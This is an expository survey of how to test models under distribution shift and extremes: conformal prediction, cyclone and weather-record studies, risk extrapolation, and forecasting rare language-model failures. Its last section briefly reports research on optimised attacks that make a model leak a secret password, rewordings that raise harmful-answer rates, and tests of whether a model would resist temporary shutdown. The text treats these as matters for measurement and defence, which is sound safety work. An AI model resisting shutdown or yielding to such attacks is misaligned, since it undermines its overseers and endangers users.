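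A few labels from the new environment can make the prediction sets smaller. Duchi and colleagues used 20 or 30 labelled cases from each environment to estimate how large the errors there tend to be, and scaled the margins accordingly. With this scaling, an unusual hospital in the calibration data no longer widens the intervals for an ordinary new hospital. The average set size fell on both datasets while coverage was maintained, although the reduction was small on the electrode data when 1 − α was close to 1.

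In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) aim for a simpler guarantee, that the interval contains the label of a single new case with probability 1 − α. The existing method for this also fails with few groups. For example, with ten calibration groups, a 95% interval is infinitely wide because 1/11 is greater than α = 0.05.

Their version uses the first few cases from the new group. They predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in different areas of California, with 20 areas as reference data. The average width of a 90% interval fell from about $531,000 without local data to $175,000 with 20 local cases, and the intervals still contained the true income 94% of the time. The proof assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its data, so the guarantee may not hold if, for example, large hospitals treat sicker patients.

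The single-case guarantee can mislead an operator, because intervals that cover every patient at nine hospitals and none at a tenth still have 90% coverage on average. The two-level guarantee explicitly limits the share of hospitals where coverage can fall below the target, but coverage at those hospitals could be as low as zero.

### Why there is no guarantee for a particular hospital

A hospital manager would like to know that the intervals work at their own hospital, not just at 90% of hospitals. Duchi and colleagues show that guaranteeing this is essentially impossible without further assumptions. Suppose environments are so varied that no particular one is likely to appear in the training data, and that a method gives every case in an environment an interval of the same width. If the method guarantees adequate coverage with 90% probability in each environment separately, then in almost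 every environment its intervals have unlimited width at least 90% of the time.

To see why, we can compare two worlds that differ only in what happens at one hospital. The training data almost never include that hospital, so they look the same in both worlds and the method returns the same interval. That interval has to be wide enough for both worlds, and for anything else that could happen there.

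Weaker guarantees can cover weighted averages over environments. For instance, an operator could apply the 1/(m + 1) bound to rural hospitals alone, but would then need 19 of them to reach 5%.

### When the next environment is not like the others

All these guarantees assume exchangeable environments, and an unpredictable shift seems to violate that assumption. The datasets give some reason for this concern. Leinonen and colleagues excluded a database from St Petersburg because its 74 half-hour recordings were so unlike the others. We can therefore learn little from their scores about how a model would perform on the next source of that kind. Hu and colleagues call their leave-one-hospital-out test "quasi-external".

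Trends over time are another problem. If a model's error rate was 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% in five successive years, the chance that next year will be the worst so far is probably much higher than the 17% (one in six) it would be if the order of the years carried no information. An evaluator can look for such trends. If the order carried no information, five different scores would rise every year only once in 120 times.

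Exchangeability doesn't require anyone to predict the shift. Each hospital may have its own scanner, patients and practices, and the evaluator doesn't need to know about any of them. A new hospital can differ from the tested ones in ways nobody expected, as long as it comes from the same process that produced them.

The operator can sometimes make the condition true by design. For example, an operator who plans to install a model in 200 hospitals can first test it in 19 of them chosen at random. However unusual the other 181 are, on average the model will do worse in at most one in 20 of them, or about nine, than it did in the worst of the 19. This guarantee covers only the hospitals on the list, under the conditions at the time of the test.

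When random choice is impossible, the bound weakens gradually. Suppose a fraction p of new environments are of a kind that the test could never have included, and the rest are exchangeable with the tested ones. The chance that the next environment is worse than all m tested ones is then at most

p + (1 − p)/(m + 1).

With 19 tested hospitals and p = 10%, the bound is 14.5% instead of 5%. The operator has to estimate p from knowledge of the setting. For a change that reaches every hospital at once, such as a new virus, p and the bound are both 100%, no matter how many hospitals the evaluator tested beforehand.

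## Testing on conditions more extreme than the training data

Leaving out one hospital or city at a time often tests a model on conditions no more extreme than those in its training data. To see how the model behaves under more extreme conditions, the evaluator has to restrict the training data to a narrower range and test on the data outside it.

### Withholding the far end

For the electricity demand model, the procedure is:

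1. Set aside some days of every temperature for testing.
2. Train a model on the other days, but only those up to 22 °C.
3. Train a control model on equally many days, drawn at random from all temperatures.
4. Plot both models' errors on the test days against the number of degrees above 22 °C.
5. Repeat this with other limits, such as 20 and 24 °C, then train the model for release on all the data.

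Without the control, the evaluator can't tell whether the first model does badly on hot days because it has never seen any, or because hot days are hard to predict. The gap between the two curves measures how much the missing data worsens the predictions. For nested testing, the inner round can withhold the days from 18 to 22 °C.

Storm strength, patient age or calendar date can replace temperature in this test. The limit of 22 °C suits this example because testing on days up to 30 °C goes eight degrees beyond it, and the released model, trained on days up to 30 °C, may be used on a day at 38 °C. The result applies to the released model only if demand changes above 30 °C in much the same way as above 22 °C, which it may not if most people switch on their air conditioners at 32 °C.

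### Checking that the withheld part is outside the support

With one input, a test case is more extreme than the training data if it exceeds the highest training value. With several inputs, there is more than one possible definition. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes two. A case is outside the convex hull if no weighted average of training cases, using non-negative weights, has the same inputs. It is outside the per-variable range if at least one input is above its highest training value or below its lowest. The second definition is stricter. For example, a hot, windy day can be outside the hull of hot, calm days and cool, windy days even if its temperature and wind speed are both within their training ranges. Zhang and colleagues used the per-variable range because hulls are hard to compute with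 many inputs, and almost every new case may then be outside the hull.

In materials science, many tests that researchers took for extrapolation turned out to be interpolation. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set up more than 700 tasks, most of them about predicting a compound's formation energy. Each task withheld a whole group, such as every compound that contains magnesium. In one large database, a neural network that reads crystals as graphs had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the withheld elements, and simpler boosted trees did so for 68%. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always giving the average.)

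To find out why, they compressed a model's representation of each compound to two dimensions with a method that keeps similar compounds close together. They then estimated the density of training compounds at each withheld compound's position, and counted the compound as outside the training region if the density was below a threshold.

| Withheld compounds | Share inside the training region | Accuracy |
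|---|---|---|
| With five or more elements | 92% | Better than on an ordinary test set |
| With magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² for the 24% outside |
| With oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| With hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

By this check, success on compounds with five or more elements is mostly interpolation, although other researchers had presented it as an emergent ability of large models. Whether a test requires interpolation or extrapolation also affects how to respond to a poor score. More training data steadily reduced the error on those compounds, but raising the number of training compounds from 10,000 to a million made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

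Whether a case is outside the support of the training data depends on how the developer describes it to the model. A language model that reads text descriptions of crystals did worse than the other models on most of the withheld elements, possibly because it treats the name of each element as an unrelated word. Those other models receive properties such as electronegativity, which place a new element between familiar ones. Similarly, giving a model sin x and cos x as inputs turned extrapolation into interpolation for the sine curve.

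The evaluator has to choose the threshold for the density check, and density tracks error only on average. The check also relies on the model's own representation, so a network that ignores what is new about a case could place that case among the training data. An evaluator should therefore check the raw inputs too.

### Systematic splits of image factors

Artificial or carefully staged images make it possible to withhold exactly one kind of novelty. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used four collections in which a few factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, determine the whole picture. The models had to recover the factors from the picture. Besides a random split, the researchers built three systematic ones:

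- Composition: each value appears in training, but some combinations don't. A model might train on small hearts and large squares, then face large hearts and small squares.
- Interpolation: training leaves out values in between, such as medium-sized hearts.
- Extrapolation: training leaves out all values above a limit, such as large hearts.

About 30% of the images went into training and 70% into testing. With six independent factors, leaving out the top 18% of each is enough to remove 70% of the images.

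The researchers trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, some of them pretrained on large photo collections. Accuracy generally fell on the systematic splits, most of all on photographs of real objects attached to a robot. On computer-drawn rooms that varied mostly in colour, the models largely succeeded at composition and interpolation but still failed at extrapolation, a difference that a single score over all three splits would have hidden.

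When only one factor was outside its training range, most of the error was in predicting that factor. For example, a network shown a heart of unfamiliar size in a familiar position could usually still predict the position. An evaluator should therefore score each output separately.

Predictions for the withheld factor moved towards the training average. Suppose sizes run from 1 to 10 and training includes only 1 to 7, which average 4. A network that predicts 4 for every heart of size 8 to 10 has a mean squared error of 25.7. The variance of all ten sizes is 8.25, so R² is 1 − 25.7/8.25, or −2.1. Schott and colleagues' charts show negative R² scores as 0, but their appendix gives the full values.

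The models also made similar mistakes. On three of the four collections, any two models' predictions for the withheld factor had a correlation of at least 0.57, while their correlation with the truth was −0.48 or lower. In Shen and Meinshausen's pollution experiment, networks disagreed widely outside the training range, which suggests using disagreement as a warning sign. Here, relying on disagreement would have given false reassurance. The networks are small by current standards, so newer ones may extrapolate better, but the design of the test doesn't depend on their size.

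### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole procedure, including the control, on FourCastNet, a real forecasting system. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. It is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

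The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

- the full data
- the data without any moment at which pressure in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed 25% of the samples and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- a control of the same size and seasonal mix, which kept all the strong cyclones and lost other samples at random
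- two sets without strong cyclones in just one region, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting points. Training each of the 25 networks took about a week on four processors. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Every network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different initial states.

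The networks trained on the full data and the controls forecast the storms fairly well, though both underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the networks that had seen no strong cyclones, storms intensified normally for about a day, then intensified more slowly near 988 hPa and barely got below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all of the 255 forecasts from each of the other two groups reached Category 5. The controls had lost just as many samples, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

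The usual scores did not reveal these missed warnings, because the three groups performed about equally on global weather, tropical weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones. A physical check would not have revealed them either. Real cyclones keep a certain balance between wind and pressure, but the forecasts violated it about as much when the training data was complete as when it left out strong cyclones.

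A check of pressure alone would have classified the withheld storms as interpolation, because storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hPa and the reduced training set contained plenty of them. Those storms didn't help the networks forecast the withheld ones, probably because other processes drive them and their winds relate differently to pressure. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones forecast intensification for all 13 Category 5 storms there, and did about as well as networks with the full data on three of them. A support check therefore needs to establish whether the training data include the same process at that strength, which takes some knowledge of meteorology.

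Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, but they tested only this one, an early model that gives a single forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three recent models, which forecast a range of outcomes, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. This result doesn't show whether the models can forecast cyclones stronger than any in their training data. Testing that would require training them without the strong cyclones.

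### Record-breaking weather and a flaw in the error plot

Testing models on record-breaking weather takes less computation because it doesn't require retraining them. Zhang and colleagues took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each place and calendar month, then collected the events of 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places on the same day.

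Zhang and colleagues compared AI weather models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF. Over all of 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, but on record-breaking events alone, HRES did better at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, mostly because the models predicted values that were not extreme enough. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

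That plot can look the same for a perfect forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that selecting cases by how extreme the outcome was also selects cases where chance pushed it up. Suppose temperature is the sum of a part that a model can forecast, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and an independent, unforecastable part with a standard deviation of 2 °C, both normally distributed. The ideal forecast of the mean is the first part. Chance contributes 4/(16 + 4), or a fifth, of the variance, and on average also a fifth of any departure from normal:

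| Actual temperature above normal | Ideal forecast, on average | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 4 °C | 1 °C too low |
| 10 °C | 8 °C | 2 °C too low |
| 15 °C | 12 °C | 3 °C too low |

The error grows linearly even though the forecaster has made no mistake. An evaluator can avoid this by ordering cases according to something known before the outcome. The electricity test does this if the day's temperature is an input, but ordering the days by demand would bring the problem back. A same-size control also helps, because the selection affects both models. The objection therefore weakens the cyclone experiment much less, even though that experiment also selected storms by their eventual strength.

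HRES has an advantage when forecasts are scored only on records that actually occurred, because it predicts extreme values much more often than models trained to predict an average. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that AI models generally do better when the score penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and added checks that count false alarms, and HRES still did better. But they compared HRES with its own analysis of the weather and most of the AI models with ERA5. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 at a coarser resolution, switching the reference data from one to the other reversed the ranking for temperature.

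A better test fixes the threshold in advance and scores every case. Van Velthoven and colleagues replace every value below the old record with that record, in both forecast and outcome, then apply the energy loss that engression uses. Suppose the record is 40 °C and a forecast gives equal chances to 39 and 42 °C. The replacement changes the 39 to 40. If the day reaches 43 °C, the loss is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and if it reaches 38 °C, the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A forecast that rules out a new record has losses of 3 and 0 in the same two cases. The score therefore penalises both misses and false alarms, and exaggerating the chance of a record doesn't improve it on average.

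By this score, four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records in 2022. For heat two days ahead, their loss was 18% to 34% lower at the old record and 55% to 62% lower at a threshold two local standard deviations beyond it. Results for wind were mixed. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached the same conclusion for record heat in all regions and confirmed it with weather station data. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) suggests that when all forecasts receive the same statistical correction, even the older models contain more information about extremes than HRES in most settings.

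The result at the far threshold should be interpreted cautiously, because only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded that threshold for heat, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred. Three of the four AI systems did worse than the ensemble on those 28 cases but offset this with fewer false alarms.

A local record can also fall within the range of the training data, since a temperature that is unprecedented in one valley may be ordinary in another that the model trained on. The 2026 results on records are therefore compatible with the failure on cyclones, where the researchers had removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole of the tropics.

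### Training on the past and scoring later years

If an operator plans to use a model for three years without retraining, the closest test is to train on data up to a past date and score the model on each of the following three years. Repeating this with several cut-off dates separates the effect of a model's age from that of one unusual year. Few repetitions are possible, because ten years of data allow at most nine tests one year ahead and five tests five years ahead, and the five-year periods overlap.

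Splitting the data by date doesn't require anyone to guess what will change. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) trained models on the 2018 version of a materials database and found that accuracy could fall severely on compounds added by 2021. Most of the 700 tasks that withheld an element or a type of crystal structure were easier than this date split. The newer data contained whatever compounds researchers had become interested in, apparently including some unlike the old ones.

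But later cases aren't necessarily more extreme. An electricity supplier learns little about heatwaves by testing its model on a mild summer, so the evaluator should report which later cases lie outside the earlier range. Wu and colleagues add that theoretical error bounds for time series hold under gradual change, but abrupt structural changes need separate treatment.

Evaluators also have to check when each model's training data actually ends. Zhang and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but the version of GraphCast they tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019. Some of the events they counted as unprecedented may therefore have had precedents in its training data. The same problem arises when a developer builds on a pretrained model whose training data includes the later years.

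### Projecting the risk of a finished model

The tests above measure how well a training procedure handles withheld extremes, unless the test data were collected after training. An evaluator can also measure the finished model's risk in two environments and project it linearly to more extreme conditions. Risk extrapolation uses such projections to train a model, but here the model stays fixed.

In the two Colored MNIST training environments, the colour-only classifier is wrong in 10% and 20% of cases, the shares of digits with a misleading colour. In the test environment the share is 90%. Going from 10% to 90% takes eight times the step from 10% to 20%, so the projected error is

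10 + 8 × (20 − 10) = −7 × 10 + 8 × 20 = 90%.

This is exactly right because the environments differ only in their proportions of helpful and misleading colours, which makes the line straight, as with the cow detector. By the argument in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the line is straight for any fixed model, including one that combines colour and shape.

Sampling error is the main practical difficulty. With 1,000 cases per environment, the two measured error rates have standard errors of 0.95 and 1.26 percentage points. The projection multiplies them by 7 and 8, and its standard error is √((7 × 0.95)² + (8 × 1.26)²), or about 12 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 66% to the maximum of 100%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 37,000 cases per environment. The table shows how quickly the uncertainty grows if each measured risk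 has a standard error of 1 point:

| Distance beyond the second environment, in steps | Weights | Standard error of the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 2 | 2.2 points |
| 3 | −3 and 4 | 5.0 points |
| 7 | −7 and 8 | 10.6 points |

If the evaluator can tell which digits have a misleading colour, measuring the error in each group and reweighting is better than projection. The colour classifier is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so reweighting gives an error estimate of 90% with hardly any sampling error. Projection is useful when the evaluator knows the proportions of the two groups but can't sort the cases into them.

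The straight-line projection fails when the new environment is not a reweighted mixture of the old ones. In the first example with β, changing β changes how X₂ arises, and the risk is a quadratic function of β. A straight line through the two training risks of the rule 0.06 · X₂ (0.32 and 0.08) gives 5.4 at β = −200, but the true risk is 338. At β = 30 the line gives −0.16, which is impossible for a squared error, so the evaluator should suspect a problem. The projection also fails for inputs outside the old support, such as blue digits.

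With two environments, the evaluator can project along only one direction of change. If hospitals differ both in their testing rates and in their share of emergency patients, the evaluator generally needs at least three environments, and an independent third change would require a fourth. Any further environment can serve as a check, because its measured risk should match the projection to within sampling error. The method applies only to quantities that are averages over cases, which excludes the AUC. The evaluator must also decide how far to project. The evaluator can use the line to find the proportion at which the risk would become unacceptable, but not to predict whether an unforeseen shift will reach that proportion.

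### Bounds from the slopes inside the data

When a straight line is too strong an assumption, it may be defensible to assume a range of slopes instead. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that a function's slope outside the data stays between its smallest and largest slopes within the data. Suppose average electricity demand is 12 units at 30 °C, the highest recorded temperature, and its slope within the data ranges from 0.5 to 2 units per degree. Average demand at 33 °C must then be between 12 + 3 × 0.5 = 13.5 and 12 + 3 × 2 = 18 units.

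The evaluator can use these limits to test the model without data from hot days. If the model predicts demand of 20 units at 33 °C, it extrapolates more steeply than the data support. If it predicts 15 and the assumption is true, its error in average demand is at most 3 units.

A second version limits the curvature instead. If the slope at 30 °C is 1.5 and changes by between −0.2 and 0.1 per degree everywhere in the data, demand at 33 °C is 12 + 4.5 plus a curvature term between −0.9 and 0.45, so it lies between 15.6 and 16.95. This interval is narrower, but it relies on a different assumption that may be harder to defend.

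With several inputs, the calculation starts from every point in the data, uses the slopes in the direction of the new case, and keeps the tightest limits. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that fits the data and satisfies the assumption lies within these limits. On a bounded range of inputs, some of these functions come arbitrarily close to each limit, so narrowing the interval requires further assumptions. The two limits coincide where there are data and move apart where there are none. The distance between them can therefore measure how much a prediction depends on extrapolation. Unlike a check of whether an input lies in the support of the data, this distance stays small for an unfamiliar input if the function hardly varies in that direction.

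The limits can be valid but too wide to be useful. On the window from −π to π, the slope of the sine curve takes every value from −1 to 1, so the assumption is true. But at 2π the limits are −3.1 and 3.1, while the sine always stays between −1 and 1. The limits can also be wrong with no sign of it in the data. If demand rises by 4 units per degree above 30 °C because everyone turns on an air conditioner, it reaches 24 at 33 °C, which is outside the limits. In practice, the slopes are estimated from noisy data, and the most extreme estimates are probably the least reliable.

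Applying the same method directly to a finished model's error curve can give badly wrong bounds, because the error may be flat throughout the training range and start to rise only at its edge, as happened with the cyclones near 988 hPa. The slopes inside the range would then wrongly imply that the error stays flat outside it. It is safer to use the curve from the withheld-end test, which plots error against distance beyond the training limit. If that curve covers eight degrees, the evaluator can use its slopes to bound the error at ten, assuming also that the released model will degrade beyond 30 °C as the test model did beyond 22 °C.

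## Forecasting rare failures of language models from small tests

Even if conditions stay the same, a model can fail in ways its test never showed. A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before users send it billions. If one query in a million leads to a harmful answer, the test will almost certainly contain no harmful answers, but a billion queries will produce about a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to project such risks from a small test to a large deployment.

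The method of Jones and colleagues relies on the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get 99 refusals and then a harmful answer. A tester who samples one answer per query learns only whether that answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues call the probability p that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. This probability is informative even when no harmful answer has appeared.

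### Projecting the highest probability

The method has four steps:

1. Draw m test queries and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest query should be roughly a one-in-n case. Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

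The forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit. Even if it is exactly right, the highest p among n queries exceeds it about 63% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S is nearly a straight line at high scores.

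In terms of p, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest p is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% reduces −log₁₀ p from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Continuing at the same rate gives:

| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
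| 1,000 (the test) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 45% |

The forecast depends heavily on a few test queries. If the highest p in the test had been 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would forecast about 6% at 100,000 queries. With a highest p of 3 in 100,000, it would forecast 0.3%. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

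Many small risks can add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk, by sampling probabilities from the test data and the fitted tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for harmful information. They projected from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to simulated deployments of up to 500,000. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, and they could compute this probability without sampling. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

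| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For projections from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses probably mattered little in practice, because some of the probabilities were as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecast of the highest p was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

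A second set of experiments used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A forecast is most useful when no system prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

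Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes projecting from a few thousand queries to millions. The experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude, but a projection from a thousand queries to a billion covers six. The last row of the table of projections therefore relies on extending a straight line far beyond the range in which Jones and colleagues checked it.

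### Why the forecast is usually too high

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast's error into parts. The first is a bias towards overestimating risk, which is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the worked example, if the true one-in-100,000 value is 1.7%, the paper's formula implies that forecasts from 1,000 queries would average about 6% (taking the average on the ψ scale). Part of the cause is probably chance scatter in the ten highest scores. Scatter in the input of a regression flattens the line, which makes high scores look more common than they are. The bias grows with the length of the projection, and Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their overestimates.

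The second part depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast tends to be too low if high scores thin out more slowly than a straight line implies, and too high if they thin out faster. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real chatbot conversations, projecting from 5,000 to 50,000. The forecasts were too high for the length of answers and for a toxicity score, apparently because both have an upper limit that the straight-line forecast doesn't include. The forecast was too low for one other score.

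The third part is the most dangerous, because it can make the forecast far too low. It arises when the test misses a rare kind of query that often causes failures. If such queries make up a share ε of the total, the chance that m test queries include none of them while N deployment queries include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If a fraction ε = 1/10,000 of queries are of the rare kind, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of them and a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. The line is then fitted only to ordinary queries. Correcting the forecast afterwards can't fix this, because the test scores would be the same if the rare queries were harmless. The tester would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one rare query.

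### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast fits it better. Their forecastability loss is

Σⱼ wⱼ · (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²,

where rank 1 is the riskiest query in a large set, and the forecast comes from a small set. The weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. At every training step, they divide a pool of queries at random into a small and a large set, fit the line to the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the loss.

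Used alone, this loss often made models more dangerous. Forecasts tend to be too high, so raising a model's actual risk brings it closer to the forecast and makes the model more predictable. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block the parts of each adjustment that would raise the risk on a query. They also add a term that preserves the model's ordinary behaviour or its performance on its main task.

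They tested the loss in two small experiments, both with a rare failure mode that the small set usually misses:

- In the password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters receives a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it. The risk is the probability that its next word is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks that the researchers had optimised against the model.
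- In the gridworld, a program has to cross an 8 × 8 grid to a goal. The risk is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. A set of 96 layouts contains 0.15 of these on average, and a set of 1,920 contains about three.

The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared error of the forecast for the riskiest case, measured on passwords and layouts that were not in the training data.

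| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast, leave the model alone | Under 20 | 6 |
| Train directly against failures | Under 20 | 15 |
| Train directly against failures, then correct the forecast | Under 20 | 26 |
| Forecastability loss | About 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability loss, then correct the forecast | About 75 | 52 |

The models also became safer. In the password game, the forecastability loss and direct training both reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, but the forecastability loss changed the model's responses to ordinary chat prompts less than a hundredth as much as direct training did. In the gridworld, the forecastability loss reduced the worst shortfall by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training.

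However, the training pool contained the rare attacks and the trap layouts. The tests used new passwords but the same type of attack. The experiments therefore show that developers can make a known rare failure easier to forecast, but not that the loss helps with a failure missing from the training pool. The gain was also much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4 over three runs. That model's forecasts were more accurate to begin with, so there was less to improve.

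### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast first requires an estimate of p for each query. If p is one in a million, estimating it by sampling answers directly from the model will take millions of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) reduces this number by importance sampling. The method samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

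Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy gives it with probability 0.2. Each time the answer appears in the copy's samples, it counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 1/2,000. In 500 samples from the copy, it appears about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000)/500 = 0.0001. In 500 samples from the original, it would probably not appear.

On 313 harmful requests, this approach matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The probabilities matter because a model that answers a request safely once may answer it harmfully another time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

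Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extend the approach to much rarer events by training the altered copy's weights. They checked the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. They used small models (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters) because checking such estimates takes a great deal of sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead searches for rare answers by making random changes to existing ones. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, that method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

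Importance sampling can also miss a failure mode. If the altered copy seldom produces one kind of harmful answer that the original produces, most estimates will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and errors by the program that judges which answers are harmful can make its estimates wrong.

### More queries of the same kind

All these forecasts extrapolate from a small number of queries to a larger number. Unlike methods that project risks from one environment to another, they assume that both sets of queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new applications for it.

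The forecast can account for a shift that makes every query in the risky tail more common by the same factor, if the operator knows that factor. If it is ten, S is ten times as large at each high score, which has the same effect as ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. The line provides no information about new kinds of query.

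Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective rewording. If users start phrasing their requests differently, the old scores may therefore predict failures poorly.

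Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the highest risk on unseen queries, but they split the 7,725 rewordings at random. With 30% in the test set, nearly every request had rewordings in both sets. The forecast assumes that seen and unseen queries come from the same distribution, and a random split makes that true. This is like testing a model on randomly chosen patients from its original hospital when it will be used at a new one. Holding out whole requests or whole topics would be a harder test.

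The choice of prompt distribution affects the result even when the tester specifies it exactly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts from an artificial distribution. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial systems. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

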